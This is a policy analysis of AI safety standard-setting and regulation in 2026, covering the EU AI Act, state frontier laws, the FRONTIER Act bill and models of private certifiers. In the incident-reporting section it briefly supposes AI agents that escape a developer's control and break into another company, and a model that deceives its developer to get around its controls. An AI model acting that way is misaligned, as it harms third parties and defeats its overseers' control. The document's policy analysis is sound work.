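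A common safety technique is worth requiring when it is dangerous for developers to use different ones, as with a signal that tells AI agents to stop. Otherwise, requiring one has little benefit and exposes every developer to the same flaws. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper Chip, a device the US government promoted in the 1990s to encrypt communications while giving law enforcement a way to read them. Few people adopted it, a researcher found major security flaws, and the government gave it up within a few years. If the government had made the chip compulsory, every user would have been exposed to those flaws.

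### Mandates, presumptions and mutual recognition

The most direct legal means is to mandate one text. A legislature can write the text into a statute, or an agency can adopt a private standard by reference. Clark and Hadfield cite a rule that requires businesses repairing car air conditioning to own equipment that meets a Society of Automotive Engineers standard. Such a rule becomes outdated when the standard is revised if it names a particular edition, but naming whichever edition is current lets a private body change the law without a vote. Waivers can let a company use a better method before the text is updated, but officials have to judge every application.

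The European Union's AI Act is more flexible, because it sets a minimum duty and presumes that anyone who follows a named standard complies. Other developers may prove compliance in their own way, and makers of general-purpose models may also use the EU Code of Practice to do so.

How much freedom a presumption leaves developers depends on what it costs to prove that another method is adequate. Suppose the named standard would cost a developer 5 and its own equally safe method would cost 4. If the proof costs 0.5, the developer keeps its own method. If the proof costs 3, the developer switches to the named standard, as it would under a mandate. A regulator who wants real alternatives must therefore keep the proof cheap, perhaps by publishing past decisions. It also needs the power to suspend the presumption quickly, or developers could still rely on a standard to show compliance after it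 had failed to address a danger.

Mutual recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts evidence prepared for another. If five jurisdictions each require an audit that costs 1, eight developers spend 40 between them, but only 8 if each jurisdiction accepts the others' audits. Developers may then have their audits done wherever the rules are easiest. Jurisdictions can limit this by accepting one another's test results but judging them against their own thresholds.

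This also requires less agreement than a worldwide standard. Mueller and Yoo observe that international negotiations over privacy and data flows have repeatedly stalled because the major powers disagree. They add that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet does, because a developer can adapt a system to one country's rules without affecting systems elsewhere.

### Purchasing, liability protection and expiry

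Requiring a standard in government contracts affects only the developers who want those contracts. A developer that earns a profit of 3 from government sales will adopt the standard only if doing so costs no more than 3. It may also build a safer version for the government and leave its other products unchanged. Purchasing requirements are therefore better for getting a promising standard its first users than for protecting the public from the least careful company.

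Conditions in a contract also need enforcement. Clark and Hadfield recount that after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, a group of American retailers wrote safety standards into their supply contracts and set up factory inspections. European retailers went further by agreeing to binding arbitration of their own commitments, which included paying for safety improvements. A representative of the International Labour Organization chaired their scheme's oversight board, on which trade unions had seats.

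Liability protection rewards a company for complying with a standard by shielding it from some lawsuits. American courts can already treat compliance with a relevant standard as evidence of reasonable care, though Mueller and Yoo note that compliance doesn't settle the case. Full protection is a much stronger incentive. Suppose a developer expects to pay damages of 10 a year, equal to the harm its models cause, and a standard costing 4 would reduce the harm to 7. The developer wouldn't adopt the standard to save 3 in damages, but it would if full protection saved it all 10.

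The victims then bear the remaining harm of 7 themselves. The developer also has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. A developer that had to pay damages would take a further precaution costing 1 to prevent harm of 3, but a protected developer would not. A rebuttable presumption of care, which a victim could overturn by showing that the developer ignored an obvious danger, would preserve some of that incentive. It would also make compliance less attractive, so the regulator has to decide whether compliance or the incentive to take further precautions matters more.

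A review date commits officials to reconsider any of these measures, but they may do so badly or late. An expiry clause forces a decision, but a good rule can lapse because a legislature was busy. To avoid that, the law can let a specific test expire while keeping the minimum duty behind it in force.

The right period differs by layer. Under the lifespans assumed earlier, a capability test has a one in eight chance of remaining useful after three years, while a report format has an 86 per cent chance. A legislature could therefore put the duty and the format in a statute and leave the tests in a schedule that an agency can change. The assumptions behind a statute can fail too. Mueller and Yoo recount that European officials spent over a year designing the AI Act for systems with a single use each, and that lawmakers had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT appeared.

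### Private regulators licensed by government

All these measures need someone who can judge whether a developer complies. Clark and Hadfield argue that governments lack the money and technical staff to keep up with AI, and that self-regulation lacks political accountability. In the "regulatory markets" they propose, the government sets the outcomes, licenses private regulators, and requires every AI company to hire one. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching those outcomes, so the government decides how safe AI must be without prescribing the method.

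*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, and California's SB 813 takes up a similar idea. Private bodies authorized by the government would certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants the government to authorize several bodies so that their approaches compete. He would regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and rules based on technical features soon miss the most capable models. A private body could also pass safety information between developers who might breach antitrust law by sharing it directly.

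The main danger in both proposals is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield themselves examine the credit rating agencies, whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, as a warning about relying on private oversight. The companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but under a voluntary scheme a developer can also choose no regulator at all. In the liability example, the developer would refuse any certification that cost more than 10, however much harm it would prevent.

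### How developers might choose a certifier

In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the sponsor of a standard wants the most sympathetic certifier whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the standard. The paper finds that sponsors of more attractive standards choose more sympathetic certifiers and offer users fewer concessions, such as cheap patent licences.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose users know only that a standard is worth between −5 and 1 to them, with every value equally likely. They won't adopt it without certification, because its average value is −2. If a certifier approves anything above −1, the standards it approves are worth zero on average, which is just enough for users to adopt. If the standard is instead worth between −4 and 2, users will adopt it even when the certifier approves anything above −2, so the sponsor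 of a more promising standard can choose a less strict certifier.

In this model, users' caution limits how lenient a certifier can be. That limit would be much weaker for AI safety, because the people who decide whether to buy an AI model are often not the people it endangers. A bank might accept a certificate that covered the AI model's reliability with customers but not whether it could help an attacker. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation reduces welfare when the standard is attractive. A regulator concerned about outsiders shouldn't rely on those results, because the market they come from includes only sponsors, certifiers and users.

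A developer that chooses a friendly certifier may still have a strong standard, however. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the theory on actual standards bodies. The most sponsor-friendly bodies required fewer concessions from sponsors, but also tended to receive higher-quality standards. Officials would have to examine the certifier's decisions, and its rejections are especially informative.

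Certifiers often keep their rejections secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains this partly by applicants' desire to avoid stigma. Secrecy can also increase a certifier's market power, because buyers become more suspicious of anyone who holds only a lower-tier certificate. A rejected applicant can then go to a less demanding certifier. If private AI regulators also kept rejections secret, the government would see a developer's certificate but not any earlier rejections. Licences should therefore require private regulators to report every application and rejection to the government, even if the public doesn't see them.

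The composition of the certifying body also matters. *Certifying New Technologies* finds that when nobody expects new information, a standards body that balances the interests of sponsors and users is an effective certifier if and only if it gives users' interests enough weight. For AI safety, the government could make the licence conditional on giving people exposed to the risks, as well as customers, a say in decisions.

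### How to pay private regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, ask how a government should pay private regulators to be thorough. In their model, a regulator chooses high or low effort. High effort costs it 1 more for each company it oversees and gives it a 60 per cent chance of detecting unsafe development, while low effort detects nothing. AI companies observe the regulator's effort and then decide whether to develop safely. Some always do, some never do, and some do only if the regulator chose high effort.

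The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company the regulator catches. Alternatively, it can make a "vigilant" payment to every regulator and take it back if the regulator fails to catch an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator's net gain per company is:

| Companies' behaviour | Regulator's effort | Bounty | Vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | High | −1 | 0.2 |
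| Always safe | Low | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | High | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| Always unsafe | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Safe only under high effort | High | −1 | 0.2 |
| Safe only under low scrutiny's absence | Low | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows both describe companies that are safe only when the regulator makes a high effort. A regulator paid by bounty earns more from these companies by making a low effort, because a high effort leads them to behave safely and leaves no violations to catch. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, Bova and colleagues find that regulators paid by bounty stop investing in detection, and companies behave as they would have without any regulators. Under vigilant payments, many regulators choose high effort and unsafe development becomes less common.

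Vigilant payments don't work perfectly. If all companies are safe, a regulator saves 1 by reducing its effort, and unsafe development can then return. If all companies are unsafe, high effort benefits the regulator only when the payment is above about 2.8. But Bova and colleagues warn that large payments also lead regulators to slow companies down when the risks are low. They find that a detection rate of about 60 per cent best matches companies' behaviour to what is good for society. However, they measure this by companies' combined payoffs, so serious harm to outsiders would justify more detection.

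The model also assumes that the government eventually discovers what a regulator missed. If it discovered only half of these failures, a low-effort regulator would keep half its payments on average, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make high effort worthwhile.

A more important limitation is that the model matches companies with regulators, so a lenient regulator doesn't attract more clients. Suppose instead that, before any government payment, each client brings a profit of 1 to a lenient regulator and zero to a thorough one. If a regulator has two clients either way, the government can make thoroughness more profitable by paying thorough regulators more than 1 per client. If leniency would raise the number of clients from two to six, a lenient regulator earns 6, so the payment must exceed 3 per client. The government could avoid this larger payment by assigning regulators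 to developers. Regulators would then compete for assignments by showing the government how much they detect.

### The case for voluntary standards

Mueller and Yoo would leave most of this work to voluntary standards that companies, researchers and civil society groups agree on together. They claim only that such standards do better than the regulation governments can realistically provide. Private bodies have more expertise, notice technical changes sooner, and can let several approaches compete. Wi-Fi, for example, became the main way of connecting devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range than Bluetooth, which many people had expected to win. Standards bodies compete too. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, helped found a new body for web standards in the 1990s after growing frustrated with how slow an existing one was.

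One objection to voluntary standards is that companies may ignore them or write weak ones. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies fear lawsuits, public criticism and stricter regulation. They recommend that governments keep the threat of regulation credible, so their case for private standards depends partly on the government being able to impose its own. They also concede that companies have strong reasons to adopt standards that make products compatible, but much weaker reasons to adopt standards that only add costs. Their argument is therefore convincing for report formats and some tests, but much less so for the required level of safety, where developers may save money by doing less.

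A regulator can still use voluntary bodies to draft the standards it names in a presumption. Mueller and Yoo point out that if civil society members are only 15 per cent of a body's participants, the body can declare consensus even when most of them object. They suggest requiring consensus within each group instead. A regulator could refuse to name any standard that lacked this consensus.

### Regulating those who adapt AI but not those who make it

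The law must also specify who has to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how this choice can reduce safety. In the scenario it analyzes, a regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The maker of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening then agree how to divide the revenue. The maker chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist can then make it safer. Either company can withdraw, which leaves both with nothing.

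In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the maker brings the model to a safety level of g and the specialist raises it to s, and they divide the revenue equally, their payoffs are:

Maker = s/2 − g²
Specialist = s/2 − (s − g)²

Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. The table shows what happens under different minimum levels if the companies keep dividing the revenue equally.

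| Minimum for maker | Minimum for specialist | Maker's level | Final level | Maker's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.40 for the specialist reduces the final level from 0.50 to 0.40. Without the rule, any safety the maker leaves out is missing from the final product, which reduces its revenue. With the rule, the specialist has to make up the shortfall, so the maker stops investing. On these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. If the companies can renegotiate, a minimum of 0.49 still backfires, and the maker takes about 88 per cent of the revenue. The paper proves that in every game of this form in which both companies receive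 part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires.

Regulating both companies, as in the last row, doubles the final level of safety and makes both better off. They couldn't achieve this by promises alone, because once the maker had reached 0.50, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75. The specialist would then earn 0.31 and the maker 0.13, which is less than the maker earned without regulation. Under the law, each company can invest knowing that the other must too. This could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

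The paper also simulates a version in which companies choose both safety and performance. Across nearly 50,000 combinations of rules and revenue shares, rules again backfire when the specialist's minimum is just below the level the market would have reached anyway. The rules that help both companies place roughly equal demands on them.

The model makes rules on specialists look more effective than they may be, because it assumes that a specialist can make up for any safety the maker left out. A hospital that adapts an AI system may be unable to remove a dangerous capability from it. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, and if they didn't, the maker would have less safety to cut. Regulators should still take the result seriously, because a cautious government may well start with modest requirements for the companies that use AI and put off regulating its makers.

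### A procedure for the regulator

A regulator can take these decisions in the following order.

1. Would developers protect the public too little even if each used the standard it liked best? If so, impose a minimum duty on the makers of models and on the companies that adapt them.
2. If every developer followed its own standard perfectly, would the mixture still endanger people or prevent officials from comparing companies? If not, leave the choice of standard open. If so, find the layer that causes the problem and consider making only that layer common.
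3. Could auditors and agencies solve the problem by accepting equivalent evidence or converting reports? If so, require them to do that.
4. Would developers agree on a common text if the regulator brought them together? If so, publish a neutral draft and a deadline, and mandate it only if they miss the deadline.
5. Is there good evidence about which text protects the public best? If so, mandate that text for the layer in question. If not, mandate a workable text now only where mixing is already dangerous. Elsewhere, name an acceptable standard in a presumption and compare it with the alternatives for a fixed period.
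6. Can officials check compliance themselves? If not, license private regulators, assign them to developers, and withhold their payment when they miss a danger.
7. How long is the text likely to stay useful? Set it to expire before then, and keep the minimum duty in force afterwards.

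## Applying the test to the AI rules of 2026

By December 2026, a frontier developer that sold its models in Europe and the United States had to comply with the European Union's AI Act and a California law, and was preparing for New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws impose minimum duties and mostly let developers set their own thresholds and choose their own tests, so none of them mandates one complete safety standard. But the three states copied so much from one another that the documents they require have nearly become a common standard.

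### Europe

The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them in August 2026. Makers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which gives them one accepted way to show that they comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance by other means.

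The Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards* explains that these rules rely on harmonised standards to turn general legal requirements into practices an auditor can check. European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing them, so in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Otherwise, companies would have had to meet the duties without the standards meant to explain how. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead on time, with the Code already in place.

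### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they handle ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a model. The law doesn't set a capability threshold or name a test, but a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework.

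New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement of legislative intent almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

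| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Not enacted |
| Who sets risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, within federal minimum requirements |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
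| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | Yearly, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order to restrict a model |

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national compliance standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the frameworks and most definitions, and the second fits the audits, deadlines and agencies. Some of the reported differences aren't real. California and Illinois both require an anonymous channel for worried employees, with monthly and quarterly updates, though Davis Wright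 Tremaine lists Illinois's channel as going beyond California's law.

The real differences add work, but they don't force a developer to break one law to obey another. A company can meet all three states' deadlines and audit requirements by hiring a qualified auditor and reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, model documentation, governance frameworks and incident reporting as common to the American laws and parts of the EU's AI Act. But Europe's stricter duties generally start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so a model can be subject to them without being covered by the American frontier laws.

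California legislators have also considered regulating the people who check developers. SB 813, still pending in April 2026, would license private verifiers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

### The federal bill

The main attempt to replace the state laws is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have over $50 million in revenue would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with $10 billion in spending and over $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge both whether they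 had kept their promises and whether their safeguards were good enough.

The original bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning incident reporting, auditing and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets.

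Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was not yet public at the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

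The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override them.

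### Voluntary standards and China's rules

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives each company some assurance about what its rivals intend but little about what they will do once a safeguard becomes expensive.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets out how an organization should manage its use or development of AI, and independent bodies can certify that a company follows it. It doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release or how to test for them, so two certified developers could have very different thresholds.

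China regulates mainly by type of service and content. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must assess its security and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content as a compulsory national standard prescribes. Mandating a common format makes sense here because platforms can detect labels automatically only if the labels follow a known format. The labeling standard barely addresses catastrophic risk, so it neither duplicates nor replaces the American laws.

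### Judgements on four parts of a safety standard

The procedure gives a different answer for each of four parts of a safety standard. These answers are judgements, and better evidence could reverse any of them.

| Part of the standard | Source of the gain | How fast it changes | Who should write it | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-report format | Part peer-adoption, part market-size, with most of the gain going to the public | Slowly | Government agencies, with developers and outside researchers | Mandate a common core |
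| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Peer-adoption for comparing results, market-size for discovering dangers | Within months | Government safety institutes and independent testers | Require testing, but wait before mandating one test |
| Capability levels that trigger safeguards | Mostly market-size, apart from a shared vocabulary | Names slowly, boundaries quickly | Developers, within a minimum set by the regulator | Set a minimum duty and require a common scale for reporting |
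| Methods of securing model weights | Market-size | Methods quickly, the required protection more slowly | Security agencies for the level, developers for the method | Set a minimum duty and leave most methods open |

### Incident-report formats

California and New York already require nearly the same incident report. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, New York's report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as critical, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The two states therefore share a common format, but it specifies little, because each company decides which technical details matter enough to include in the statement.

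The definitions of an incident are a more serious problem. In California, unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require death or injury in either case. If thieves stole model weights ten times in a year and one theft led to an injury, federal officials would be entitled to ten reports and California to one, so nobody could pool the two sets of figures.

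The Hugging Face breach shows how much the wording matters. If a developer lost control of its agents and they broke into another company in a similar way without injuring anyone, the FRONTIER Act would require a report. California would probably require one only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Governments should therefore mandate common definitions and core questions now, in machine-readable form, with space for unforeseen details. California's law lists what its reporting system must include and seems to leave room for more questions without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary prescribe formats and add questions by regulation. A separate Republican bill from June 2026, listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) as the AI Incident Reporting Act, also covers incident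 reporting.

A common deadline is less important, because developers can meet the shortest one. Duplicate filing is a bigger nuisance. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers there must report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, so from January 2027 a single incident could require four filings in three states. California will accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that it has designated as equivalent, but its law has no such provision for another state's rule. The three states could avoid much of the duplication by agreeing on one form and sharing the reports.

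The first test of this judgement will come in January 2027, when California must start producing annual anonymized figures on the incidents it has reviewed. If analysts can combine these with figures from New York and Europe without losing much information, converting reports would be enough without a mandate. If many serious incidents don't fit the existing definitions, governments should revise the definitions before making them a common standard.

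### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Current American laws require developers to describe their testing but not to use any particular test. California requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A reader can learn from these summaries that two companies tested whether their models help with biological weapons, but still not know whose model helps more.

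A common test would make that comparison possible, but a test named in a statute would probably become outdated while the statute was still in force. Thomas (2026) observes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4.

The FRONTIER Act is more flexible. Each organization applying for a verifier's licence must propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. It can lose the licence if its methods become obsolete, or if it failed to warn of inadequate safeguards in models it approved. Losing a licence for missing a danger is much like forfeiting one of Bova and colleagues' vigilant payments.

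However, developers would hire their own verifiers under the bill, so they could look for a lenient one. Verifiers would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make bad results harder to hide. But if each model has only one verifier, nobody will know whether a good result reflects a safe model or an easy test. The Under Secretary could pay a second verifier to assess a random sample of models.

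Thomas would have the industry write the tests, under government supervision. His example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an American self-regulatory body that more than 3,000 brokerage firms must join. Its minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the government has 60 days to reverse them. A similar procedure would suit tests that change every few months. But an AI version would have perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, and every member would know how its own models scored on a proposed test. Thomas would add independent directors to guard against this conflict of interest. Safety institutes would still be better at writing the tests, with advice from developers, because the institutes don't sell models.

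For now, regulators should require developers to test their models, disclose their methods, and give outsiders enough access to repeat the tests. Regulators can name acceptable tests for a year at a time. Two findings would each justify mandating one common test sooner. The first is that verifiers reach very different results on the same model and developers tend to hire the more lenient ones. The second is that a test still identifies dangerous models after several generations of models. If developers began training models to pass the named tests, even a one-year endorsement would be too long.

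### Capability levels that trigger safeguards

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in similar terms, as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The definitions differ slightly in what help with weapons they cover. California counts expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while the federal bill counts any help that isn't publicly available and adds cyber weapons. But the definitions don't specify how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, and each developer decides that for itself.

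California's penalties may encourage developers to promise weak safeguards, because a company can be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for promising very little. Developers can also weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publicity might deter some of them, but a legal minimum would be more reliable.

The FRONTIER Act would supply such a minimum, but verifiers might find it hard to apply because they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. A verifier that put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would expect a loss of $10 billion and accept the model's safeguards, while one that put it at 3 per cent would expect a loss of $30 billion and reject them. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities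 precisely, so this rule needs more specific requirements to support it, such as a duty to add safeguards when a model gives novices substantial help with a weapon.

Most of the benefit of triggers comes from every developer having adequate ones, but in an emergency officials also need to understand quickly what a company means by "High" or "Critical". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose study PYMNTS summarizes, argues for a shared language of risk that would connect developers' frameworks with existing ISO standards for risk management. A regulator could publish a simple scale and require each developer to say where its own levels fall on it. Developers could then keep their own triggers, and officials would have to learn only one scale.

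The laws share one trigger, the 10²⁶ training operations that bring a model within their scope. It is easy to measure before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must review its definitions every year and can recommend changes in either direction. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

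Two findings would justify common triggers. The first is that tests are reliable enough for outsiders to place every developer's models on the same scale, which would give a common boundary a definite meaning. The second is evidence that developers are loosening their levels in response to one another. But if translating company levels into a public scale confuses officials in emergency exercises, the regulator should drop the public scale.

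### Methods of securing model weights

A thief who copies the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's other safeguards. Everyone gains when developers prevent this, whichever method they use.

A common security system could attract attackers. Suppose that finding a flaw in the system costs an attacker 4, that the first set of stolen weights is worth 3, and that each further set is worth 1. Attacking a single developer isn't worthwhile. If six developers use the same system and one flaw opens all of them, the attacker gets 3 + 5 = 8 for the same 4. This risk is a reason not to make sharing compulsory, but it doesn't rule out sharing, because six companies could afford a better system if they split the expense.

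American laws require too little security for unreleased model weights. California requires large developers to describe their security practices for these weights and follow them, but sets no minimum. Europe's Code of Practice is closer to what is needed, because under it signatories specify the kinds of attacker that their security must withstand. A regulator could make this a legal minimum, with stronger protection for more dangerous models. Intelligence and security agencies should help set it, since they know more than developers about what hostile governments can do. Independent experts could then check compliance by trying to break in.

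Regulators that otherwise leave methods open could still require some basic precautions. Thomas reports that recent reductions in cybersecurity risk among insured companies came largely from long-established practices, such as prompt software updates and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). These practices change slowly and work alongside other defences, so requiring them everywhere would do little harm.

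The judgement against a common method would change if investigations showed that most thefts succeeded because the same safeguard was missing, or if attempted break-ins showed that one system was far stronger than the alternatives. Reports of thefts that injured nobody would provide much of this evidence, which is another reason to collect them.

### Positions on a single standard

At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked governments not to adopt divergent AI rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Amodei urging countries to "resist the temptation to splinter". The companies have a commercial reason to want this, since a single set of rules would let them sell the same product everywhere.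 Brookings acknowledges that this concern is legitimate.

In Washington, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, makes a similar case for a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About 94 per cent of that would be extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Only a few states have passed comprehensive laws on frontier safety, so even if the estimate were right, it would be of very little use in deciding whether to override those laws.

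Matt Schruers, who heads the association, gave a better argument at a panel discussion in December. His example, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, was laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. A company can't resolve that conflict by meeting the stricter rule. But the example comes from online safety, and the three frontier laws don't seem to conflict in this way.

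State legislators reply that Congress has not acted and that states can try different approaches. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states.

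States have mostly enacted the same text on frontier safety, so the claim that they are experimenting is only partly true there. Fiefia's own bill, which died in the Utah Senate after the White House opposed it, used the same computing threshold and 15-day reporting deadline as California. Illinois's audits are the most useful experiment so far, and they don't begin until 2028. A federal law that replaced them before then would prevent a comparison of developers' conduct before and after audits, unless its own audits had already started.

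Trahan's revised plan would let states go further than the federal law. Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, similarly told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. A federal minimum works well for audits, security and risk thresholds, where one rule can clearly be stricter than another, but badly for report formats. If a state asked for the same facts in a different order, its form would be neither more nor less protective than the federal one, and developers would have to fill in both. Congress should therefore make federal safety requirements a minimum and the federal reporting format exclusive, while letting states ask extra questions.

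The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The bill would give developers at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, so if the state duties ended at enactment, they could spend most of that year without an enforceable framework.

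Brookings would accept the companies' G7 proposal if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. It cites two precedents from finance. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering risk a blacklist, and national regulators enforce the Basel Committee's rules on bank capital. (Its commentary dates the Basel Committee to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974.) Both precedents show that countries can agree on a text and enforce it separately, without a world regulator.

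Modem makers adopted V.90 although the ITU couldn't compel them to, because they had more to gain from compatibility than from holding out. A common reporting format might spread the same way, so the Brookings commentary goes too far in treating a voluntary standard as a mere suggestion. It is right about standards that mainly impose costs, such as security requirements. The commentary also calls for the new standards to cover competition, including access to computing power. Including competition could delay agreement on safety, since developers and cloud providers have far more to lose from those rules than from a common incident report.

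Brookings' 2024 commentary *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argued for uniform, enforceable safety standards because a voluntary code is only as strong as its weakest participant. That is a good argument for a minimum duty but not for a common standard, and the commentary also called for the market to reward companies that exceeded the minimum.

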